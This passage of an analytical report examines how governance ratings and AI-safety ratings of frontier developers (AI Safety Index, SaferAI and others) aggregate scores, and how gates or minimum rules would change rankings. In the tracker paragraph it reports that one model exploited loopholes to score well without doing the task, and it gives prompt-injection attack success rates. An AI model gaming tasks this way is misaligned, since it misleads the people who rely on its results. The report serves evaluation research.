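A score may fail to predict trouble because governance has little effect on that kind of trouble, or because the score does not measure governance. The commercial ratings show signs of the second problem. CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, but the other five pairs of ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.08). CGQ's scores for takeover defences in 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, although companies seldom change these defences. Daines and colleagues suspect the rater changed its formula.

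Black, Yurtoglu and three co-authors studied this question, which researchers call construct validity, using indices they had built for Brazil, India, Korea and Turkey. They chose different provisions for each country because the same provision can mean different things in different places. In Brazil and Turkey, for example, many companies had no independent directors, so having one set a company apart. Korean and Indian law already required more than one, so investors there would have learned nothing from checking for one. They grouped the provisions into subindices, such as board structure and disclosure, and averaged the subindices with equal weights.

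Testing whether the indices predicted market value would not have shown whether they were valid. As Black and Yurtoglu explain, an index can predict value because it is correlated with something else that drives value. It can also measure governance well but fail to predict value, if the theory linking governance to value is wrong. Black and Yurtoglu therefore checked whether provisions within a subindex tended to occur together, and whether the subindices were distinct from each other.

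All four overall indices had reasonable validity by these tests, but some subindices did not seem to measure a single concept. In the journal article, de Carvalho, Yurtoglu and their co-authors advise caution about basing company changes or legal reforms on research that uses governance indices, because the validity of most such indices is uncertain.

### What reliability statistics can show

Naidu, McCullough and Peerbhai, in *Towards better governance* (2024), applied similar tests to an index for South Africa. It covers 266 listed companies from 2004 to 2021, with 3,169 yearly observations, and gives equal weight to 20 yes-or-no provisions from the country's voluntary governance code. The researchers call it highly reliable because it scores 0.832 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the items in a test go together:

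α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of provisions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. In the South African index r is 0.198, so a company that meets one provision is only slightly more likely to meet another. Alpha is high because there are 20 provisions, as Naidu and colleagues acknowledge. With the same average correlation, 4 provisions would give an alpha of 0.50 and 65 would give 0.94. A designer can therefore raise alpha by adding more provisions that are just as weakly correlated.

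The researchers also write, incorrectly, that an alpha of 0.832 means 83.2% of the variables are reliable. This can't be a count of provisions, since 83.2% of 20 is 16.6, which is not a whole number. Alpha describes the total score and, under certain assumptions, is the share of the variation in that score that comes from whatever the provisions have in common.

A high alpha is useful to an assessor who wants to rank companies by their general compliance, because the ranking depends less on which provisions happened to be on the list. But alpha does not measure whether the index detects failures. It is calculated only from the provision scores, so it would be the same whether every low scorer collapsed or none did.

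Designers who try to maximise alpha may remove the provisions most useful for detecting a critical failure. Suppose 19 provisions have an average correlation of 0.2 with each other, and a twentieth, such as a ban on secret loans to directors, is unrelated to the rest. Alpha is 0.81 with the twentieth provision and 0.83 without it. A designer maximising alpha would therefore drop the twentieth, although it is the only provision that would reveal a company that meets the other 19 but secretly lends its directors money.

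Naidu and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of provisions that vary together. Seven components explained 63% of the variation in the scores. Two provisions, on the frequency of board meetings and on describing internal controls, did not contribute strongly to any component, and the researchers infer that neither is essential to explaining variation in compliance. Internal controls could still be important for safety, since the few companies that fail a widely met provision might be the ones to worry about.

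*An integrated corporate governance index for Spain* (2025) adds a test of its index against an outcome, market value. The index covers 130 listed companies from 2007 to 2018, with 1,039 observations, and combines compliance with governance codes, ownership, boards and the transparency of accounts. Companies with higher scores had higher market values, after statistical adjustments meant to rule out reverse causation and some hidden differences between companies. This is better evidence than alpha alone that the index captures something investors care about, but it doesn't show that the index can identify companies that are about to fail.

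### Why raters disagree

If raters disagreed mostly about weights, changing how they combine their scores would be the obvious way to improve them. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, tested whether this was so by comparing six major raters' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The overall ratings correlated at 0.54 on average, and the governance ratings at 0.30, the lowest of the three areas.

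The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as corruption or water use, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings from these category scores. This allowed them to split the difference between any two ratings into three parts:

difference = scope + measurement + weights

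The scope part comes from categories that only one of the two raters covers. To isolate measurement, the researchers gave both raters the same weights on the categories they share, so any remaining difference came from the scores. The weights part is the disagreement left after subtracting scope and measurement. On average across all 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

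The share of disagreement due to weights was highest, at 22%, for Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, which cover many of the same categories. It was negative for some pairs that included MSCI, because differences in weights partly cancelled differences in scope. With another method of splitting the disagreement, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. Measurement was also the largest source of disagreement in data from 2017.

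These results are good evidence that aggregation is not the main problem with ratings. If two raters give a company different scores for corruption, agreeing on the weight of corruption will not reconcile them. The raters disagreed even about simple facts on the public record, such as whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, where the correlation between their scores was only 0.59. If half of all companies separate the two jobs, that correlation between yes-or-no scores means the raters disagree about one company in five. A gate on that provision would fail many companies because of a rater's mistake.

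Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others. This effect explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. An assessor with a good general impression of a company may therefore overlook a critical failure, and no aggregation rule can account for a failure that the assessor did not record.

### Would this method detect a gate?

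Berg and colleagues assumed that every rater uses a weighted total with no negative weights, and estimated those weights. They then broke down the disagreement between the ratings this model reproduced, not between the published ratings. If a rater capped the scores of companies involved in corruption, part of the cap's effect might show up as a larger weight on corruption. The rest would fall in the gap between the published and reproduced ratings, which the 6% does not cover.

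That gap limits how large a hidden gate could be. A gate that lowered the ratings of 9 of the 924 companies by two standard deviations each would account for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. The model leaves 21% of the variation unexplained for MSCI, 10% for Sustainalytics and 8% for Refinitiv, so all three could contain such a gate. It leaves only 2% for S&P Global and 1% for KLD, so those two could contain one only if the estimated weights had absorbed much of its effect.

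The researchers also tried neural networks, which can learn more complicated rules than a weighted total. These did clearly better only for MSCI, apparently because its weights vary by industry. But the researchers judged the networks by their overall fit on a random tenth of the companies, or about 92, so a gate that affects 1% of companies would apply to about one of them. Companies covered by all six raters also tend to have higher ratings, so the sample of 924 probably left out many that would fail a gate.

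The close fit for most raters suggests that they use something near a weighted total. Legal sanctions may count for very little in that total. Three of the six raters recorded environmental fines, and the estimated weight on fines was zero for all three.

A study of disagreement also cannot show whether the raters are right. If all six used the same scores and the same weighted total, they would agree, but they could all pass a company that had committed a critical failure. To test whether a gate would do better, researchers would need provision scores from before the failures, both for companies that failed and for those that did not. They could then apply both rules to these scores and count each rule's false passes and false fails.

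## How do current ratings of frontier AI developers reach their totals?

The two most detailed ratings of frontier AI developers are the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks. Both average scores to reach their totals, and neither has a gate or a cap, but they rank some companies differently. The case of Meta and Google DeepMind suggests that these differences come more from what each rating covers than from how it combines scores, which is consistent with what Berg and colleagues found for ESG ratings.

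### How the AI Safety Index averages its grades

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the index was the Summer 2026 edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in July. For each domain, the Institute's staff prepare a grading sheet that lists what every company does on every indicator and describes the grades in words. In the governance domain, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent application, and an F means no credible accountability.

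The Institute assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise, so not all seven grade every domain. If R reviewers grade a company in one domain and give it g_1 to g_R grade points, its score for that domain is:

D = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_R) / R

Its total over the six domains is:

T = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_6) / 6

OpenAI scored 2.54 for risk assessment, the highest score in that domain, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. A sixth of that score, or 0.42, counted toward OpenAI's total of 2.28, and the other five domains contributed the remaining 1.86.

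| Company | Total | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
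| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Since the December 2025 edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

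The Future of Life Institute rounds every score down to the nearest grade boundary when it assigns letter grades. OpenAI's 2.54 for risk assessment is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it becomes a C+, the same grade Anthropic and Google DeepMind got with lower scores. The Institute averages the unrounded scores, so averaging Anthropic's six letter grades gives 2.55 instead of the published 2.66. The Institute also gives OpenAI two overall grades, a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Only the C fits the published boundaries, because OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is below 2.3.

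One reviewer can decide a grade this close to a boundary. Suppose three reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain. If one of them had given a B- instead of a C+, the domain score would be 0.13 higher and the total 0.02 higher, about enough for a C+ overall. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Because every domain counts for a sixth of the total, an indicator's influence depends partly on how many others share its domain. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7%. Supporting outside safety researchers, an existential safety indicator, would then count two and a half times as much as reporting serious incidents to governments, an information sharing indicator. Reviewers can choose other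 weights, and the grading sheet makes describing their choices optional.

This freedom also lets a reviewer treat one very bad fact as decisive, like a gate. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for instance, scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic and had suppressed dissent in other cases. Averaging the reviewers' grades then dilutes that judgement. If one reviewer gives a company an F over a single failure and two others give it a B, the company gets a C for the domain.

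The Institute acknowledges other limits of the index. The index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, so poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice, and it may undervalue things that leave few documents, such as safety culture. One reviewer considered the domain on current harms unrepresentative of real harm. The Institute agrees that benchmark results and documented incidents probably understate harm, and it wants readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. It also sees a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent.

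### Where pledges and laws enter the index

The EU Code and the Seoul commitments are among the ten indicators on information sharing, so with equal weights each signature would count for a sixtieth of the total, or at most 0.07 points out of 4.3. For the Seoul commitments, the Institute also records whether each signatory has published its promised safety framework and how far it has implemented it.

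| Company | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed; framework published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Declined | Signed; framework published and substantially implemented |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress |
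| Mistral | Signed | Signed; no framework published |
| Z.ai | No public position | Signed; no framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Not signed |

The third column shows which signatories kept their promise to publish and which broke it, but it is less reliable on implementation. Anthropic's classification, for example, comes from its own answer to the Institute's survey.

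Signatures also count in the domain on safety frameworks. The Institute writes that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which have no published framework, got extra credit only for signing relevant commitments. This seems inconsistent with its table, in which DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed neither instrument. Elsewhere it attributes the small increase in Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores to their dedicated safety teams.

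The two signatures cannot have counted for much. Mistral signed both and got an F for safety frameworks and a D- for information sharing, while Alibaba Cloud signed neither and scored one step higher in both. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

Legal duties affect scores less directly. The Future of Life Institute gives reviewers the EU Code's provisions, the American state laws, and a summary of Chinese regulation only as background, without grading thresholds, so companies do not lose a fixed number of points for a breach.

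Complying with the EU Code also does not automatically raise a company's score. Signatories commit to including a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, in their report on that model. The corresponding indicator measures whether the company publishes the prompt, so a signatory can keep this commitment without earning credit on the indicator. Google DeepMind and Mistral both signed the Code but publish no system prompts for their deployed models.

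Legal duties can still raise a grade. The Institute believes Z.ai's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. As in the ASEAN scorecard, the total does not show how much of a company's credit comes from conduct the law requires.

### How SaferAI combines 65 criteria

SaferAI's totals are easier to reconstruct because Stelling and colleagues publish the weights, the scores and the reasoning behind them. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on risk governance. Two more researchers then checked for consistency across companies.

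Because the four dimensions count equally, Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

Some criteria describe different ways of achieving the same thing. On these, the researchers take the highest of the alternative scores. A company that promises no rigorous evaluation of its own can still get full marks if it commits to rigorous evaluation by outsiders:

x = max(x_internal, x_external)

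Under the maximum rule, a company that earns 10% for its internal evaluations and 75% for external ones gets 75%, whereas an average would give it 42.5%. This rule is the opposite of the minimum rule and the most compensatory of the power means, which approach it as the exponent p goes to infinity. It makes sense when one safeguard can fully replace another, but when two safeguards protect better than one, it gives a company with both no more credit than a company with only the better one.

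| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
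| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Totals range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop it. They describe the resulting standard as an aspirational benchmark.

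The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the weighted total a company would get if it matched the highest score among the 12 companies on every criterion. The ceiling of 54% is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The gap is largest in risk governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet.

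The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because it combines 65 highest scores, and the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be an overestimate. Adding a company can raise the ceiling but can't lower it, so a later edition with more companies could show a higher ceiling even if no company had improved.

The legal status of a practice does not affect this calculation. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU Code, but they leave mapping the two to future work. The Seoul commitments affect only which companies are scored, because the researchers include only those that kept the promise to publish a framework. A signatory that published no framework is missing from the table, while in the AI Safety Index it gets a low grade. If the six signatories without a framework had each received a zero, SaferAI's median would be 13.5% instead of 18%.

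The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. An organisation that helps write a framework knows what its own rating criteria reward. This does not mean that the researchers favoured G42, and readers can check the published reasoning for each of its scores.

Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored this policy instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because the policy was more comprehensive. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic released version 3, in which it retreated from an earlier promise to pause development. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the paper's figures are best read as a record of the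 earlier frameworks.

### Other ratings and trackers

AI Lab Watch, a website by Stein-Perlman (2025), rates companies on safety practices well beyond written frameworks, giving each a percentage in several categories. In 2025, Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32% and xAI 28%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%. Google DeepMind led on planning for dangerous capabilities with 26%, followed by Anthropic with 14%, and OpenAI scored 0%. The site was last updated in September 2025, so the scores do not reflect later conduct.

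Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models. It covers 15 areas, such as how companies obtain their training data and how they monitor a model after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, the third, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

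Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition has new indicators and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages cover different sets of companies and questions. Companies that signed the EU Code tended to score slightly higher, but this could be because more open companies are more willing to sign. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could get a high score by describing poor safety practices in detail.

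Some comparisons don't give totals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a table showing which elements each company's safety policy contains, such as a plan for updating the policy. A reader can see what a policy lacks, but not how good the included elements are. The table also omits differences in approach, which METR describes in the text. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies.

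The newest tracker covers models instead of companies. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it processes, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without properly doing the task in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who rates Google on these benchmarks therefore has to decide which model to use, or how to combine the results of several.

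eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley that also evaluated risk management at several of these companies.

### Why the ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta in two ratings and just behind it in SaferAI's.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
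| AI Safety Index, overall | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | C | C- |

The final averaging in the AI Safety Index cannot explain the disagreement. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so it would rank higher under a weighted average with any positive weights, a geometric mean, or a minimum rule.

SaferAI's ranking depends more on the weights. Meta leads in three of the four dimensions, but Google DeepMind leads by 7 points in risk treatment. Meta's rounded dimension scores average 21.25 and Google DeepMind's average 20.5. If risk treatment had a weight of a third instead of a quarter, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be narrowly ahead. The two companies are practically tied in this rating but far apart in the others, and that difference needs explaining.

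The totals depend mostly on what the ratings cover. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the safety frameworks, where Meta had made some unusually specific commitments. Meta described concrete scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. It scored 41% on this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the 12 companies. It also made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind covered more kinds of risk but used looser wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

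The reviewers for the AI Safety Index considered much more than frameworks, and most of this extra evidence was bad for Meta. They noted Meta's conduct towards internal critics and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta also declined to sign the EU Code and submitted no report under the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, while Google DeepMind did both. None of this affects SaferAI's scores. Like the Index, AI Lab Watch covers practices outside the frameworks, and it gave Meta 0% for both planning and sharing information about risks.

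The safety frameworks domain provides a partial test of this explanation. There, the Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the grading to its own reviewers. The two companies differ by less than 0.6 grade points in this domain, compared with at least a full point in information sharing. The reviewers came much closer to SaferAI's result when they looked at roughly the same things.

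The reviewers still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, possibly because people scored the same material differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that two assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a vague commitment deserves 25% or 50%. The reviewers also weighted the four indicators as they liked and had newer evidence, since Meta had published another version of its framework. Nobody can separate these effects without the reviewers' individual scores.

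The ratings also share some of their sources. Besides using SaferAI's indicators, the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research for its domain on existential safety. An error in that list could therefore affect both organizations' ratings, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings.

Differences in what ratings cover can also change a leading company's rank. Anthropic came first in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment, but ranked in the middle of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where companies lose points for disclosing little about training data and computing power. An investor concerned with catastrophic risk and a customer who wants to know what a model was trained on may reasonably prefer different ratings.

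### An early warning against a single grade

Researchers were scoring AI developers before most safety frameworks existed. Ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices that the British government had proposed. No company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI used different standards and evidence, so its lower top score of 34% does not mean that companies got worse. The Centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

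In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way of grading frameworks without reducing them to one number. They suggested seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of staff |
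| Assurance: can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders would use 21 indicators as guidance, such as whether the framework has safety margins. The grades could come from a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts, or from a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their grades and then revise them. In an audit, graders would also see confidential documents and interview staff. Secrecy would then hinder them less than it hinders the current ratings, but the company would have to cooperate.

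Alaga and colleagues advised against an overall grade partly because the criteria are not equally important. They pointed out that a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even with an A on every other criterion. If an A counts as 100% and an F as 0%, that framework averages 71%, although graders have no reason to believe it would keep risks at an acceptable level.

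Alaga and colleagues also expected readers to combine the grades in their heads with equal weights, whatever the graders recommended. They therefore mentioned a possible formula:

(w_1 × effectiveness) × (w_2 × adherence) × (w_3 × assurance)

Multiplying the category scores gives the example framework a zero, because it fails both criteria for effectiveness. The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same number, w_1 × w_2 × w_3. To make one category matter more than another, an assessor would have to use the weights as exponents, as in the geometric mean.

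The formula also protects less well against a single failure. Suppose an assessor averages the criteria within each category before multiplying, and a framework gets an F on credibility but an A on the other six criteria. Its effectiveness score is then 50%, and its overall score is also 50% if all weights are set to 1. An assessor who considers credibility indispensable would still need a gate on that criterion.

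No rating of frontier AI developers appears to have adopted such a gate or a cap by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is the minimum standard for AI model safeguards that the non-profit FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The standard lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. Because it applies to models rather than developers, a developer could meet it without publishing a safety framework or protecting its whistleblowers.

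## Do AI developers' total scores hide critical failures?

Anyone can apply gates and other strict rules to the published scores of AI developers. In SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index, stricter rules change the companies' ranking only slightly, but they can greatly change how many pass.

### SaferAI's scores under three rules

The table shows the geometric mean and the minimum of each company's four dimension scores alongside the average that Stelling and colleagues published. The geometric means and minimums are this report's own calculations from the rounded dimension scores, not SaferAI's.

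| Company | Published total | Rank | Geometric mean (own arithmetic) | Rank | Minimum (own arithmetic) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 1 | 32.4 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2 | 33.0 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| G42 | 24 | 3 | 23.0 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Meta | 21 | 4 | 20.8 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 19.7 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 6= | 15.9 | 7 | 7 | 9= |
| Amazon | 18 | 6= | 17.1 | 6 | 11 | 6= |
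| xAI | 16 | 8= | 13.9 | 9 | 5 | 11= |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 8= | 14.9 | 8 | 11 | 6= |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 10.8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Naver | 10 | 11 | 9.2 | 11 | 7 | 9= |
| Cohere | 8 | 12 | 7.4 | 12 | 5 | 11= |

Anthropic leads on the average because it scores 49 for risk governance, compared with OpenAI's 35. OpenAI's scores on the other three dimensions total 98, compared with Anthropic's 88. OpenAI would lead on the average if risk governance were weighted below about 19% instead of 25% and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. OpenAI leads under both stricter rules because its scores are more even, ranging from 28 to 38, while Anthropic's range from 21 to 49.

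A slightly stricter rule reverses the two companies' order. They change places at about p = 0.4 in the power mean, where p = 0 gives the geometric mean and p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean.

Only the minimum rule produces a secure lead. OpenAI leads by only 0.7 points on the geometric mean, and rounding in the published dimension scores could account for that if nearly all eight errors favoured OpenAI. Anthropic's one-point lead on the average is about as fragile. Scoring a criterion of average weight at 25% instead of 50% lowers the total by about 0.4 points, so three such judgements could put OpenAI first.

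xAI is the clearest case of a low score that the total does not reveal. It scored 22, 21 and 16 on three dimensions but only 5 on risk treatment, which covers the measures that keep a model secure and stop people from misusing it. Its total is the same as that of NVIDIA, whose lowest score is 11. Under the minimum rule, NVIDIA rises to a tie for sixth and xAI falls from a tie for eighth to a tie for last. Microsoft's total of 18 similarly conceals a 7 for risk identification. A gate of 10% on every dimension would therefore fail Microsoft and pass NVIDIA, although Microsoft has the higher total.

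Most of the order stays the same, however. The minimum rule reverses only five of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 companies. The geometric mean reverses only one, Anthropic and OpenAI, and breaks the two ties in the published totals. The average is therefore good enough for a reader who wants a rough ranking.

These calculations show how much the results depend on the rule, but not which ranking best tracks real risk. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare the companies' scores with later records of serious harms or near misses, as Daines and colleagues did with restatements. The scores also cover only written commitments, so xAI's actual safeguards could be better or worse than its 5% for risk treatment suggests.

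### Gates on the AI Safety Index

A company with an A in five of the AI Safety Index's six domains and an F in the other would score (5 × 4.0 + 0) / 6 = 3.33, which is a B+. Five A+ grades and an F average 3.58, so a company with one F can still get a B+ overall, but nothing higher. Four As and two Fs average 2.67. Anthropic, which had no F, got the same score in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition of the index, published in December 2025, and it was the highest of any company.

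No company in the Summer 2026 edition has a record that uneven, but the aggregation rule still affects who passes. The next table shows how many of the nine companies would fall short of a required grade. We calculated these counts from the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published.

| Required grade | Fail on the overall grade | Fail if every domain must reach it | Fail if every domain except existential safety must reach it |
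|---|---|---|---|
| D- | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Three companies (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have an F overall, while six would fail a gate requiring at least a D in every domain. Part of this difference comes from the gate's higher standard. If the assessor required at least a D overall, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would also fail, because each has a D-. Only Meta would meet that overall standard but fail the gate. It ranks fourth with a D+ overall, but has an F for existential safety and a D- for current harms.

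All nine companies would fail a gate of C, because none scored above a D+ for existential safety. Without that domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass. Google DeepMind would still fail because of its C- for governance, although its overall grade is a C. Applying the gate to all six domains would show that the whole industry falls short on existential safety, but it would give Anthropic and Mistral the same result.

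The Winter 2025 edition also gives numerical domain scores, and all eight companies scored lowest in existential safety. A minimum rule would therefore have ranked them on that domain alone, and the 31 indicators in other domains, out of 35 in total, would have had no effect. Anthropic would still have come first with 1.22, but Google DeepMind, with 1.15, would have overtaken OpenAI, with 1.00.

The geometric mean changes less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI keep their places in the Winter edition, with scores of 2.53, 2.17, 2.01 and 1.01. Meta and Z.ai are practically tied at 0.98. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which average 1.02 and 0.98, fall to zero because every reviewer who graded them on existential safety gave them an F.

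A strict rule makes the choice of domains more contentious. The Institute includes existential safety because it considers planning for existential risks urgent, though it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A reader who trusts the panel less can discount one domain in an average, but not when that domain alone decides the result.

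Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers who release their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. One of the index's indicators for current harms is whether a developer prevents users from removing safeguards by further training. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Mistral loses some points for this when the indicators are averaged. But if the indicator were a pass-or-fail requirement, every developer of open models could fail the whole assessment, so an assessor would first have to decide whether open release is itself a critical failure.

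### Failures inside a domain

The recalculations so far start from scores that are already averages of many criteria. OpenAI leads Anthropic 28 to 21 under the minimum rule, but that lead would disappear or shrink to almost nothing if an assessor applied the rule directly to the 65 criteria. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, so no company's minimum could exceed 10%. At least seven would tie at zero because their frameworks do not mention internal audit.

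OpenAI nevertheless has the highest score for risk identification. It scored 63% for classifying known risks, which helps lift its average for the dimension to 32%. Whether its near-zero score on unknown risks is a critical failure depends on how likely the next serious danger is to fall outside the known categories. Stelling and colleagues consider this gap important because AI capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably.

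The AI Safety Index has the same problem. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that tests whether a model makes people better at causing harm, and no company ran one on its flagship model. Reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Uplift trials and independent review are two of the six indicators for risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in that domain. All three would meet a minimum grade of C for risk assessment without having run an uplift trial on their flagship models.

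Governance is another example. The companies with whistleblowing policies score reasonably well on reporting channels and on the subjects that employees can report. But even the best of them score at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that their systems work. An employee could therefore have several ways to raise a concern but little assurance that anybody will investigate it properly. Anthropic still got a B for governance, partly because the domain also covers company structure.

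OpenAI's external testing shows how a grade can hide the timing of a safeguard. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it reported that some of this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A dangerous model could have done harm inside the company before this testing was complete. Reviewers criticised this gap but also credited OpenAI with the broadest risk assessment of any company, and its C+ reflects both judgements.

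An assessor needs the result for the individual indicator to apply a gate to any of these failures. SaferAI publishes scores for each criterion, which makes this possible. The AI Safety Index grades whole domains, so a reader would have to judge the evidence again. Neither rating lets a reader apply a gate to practices that companies keep secret, such as how they protect their model weights.

### The weakened pledges to pause

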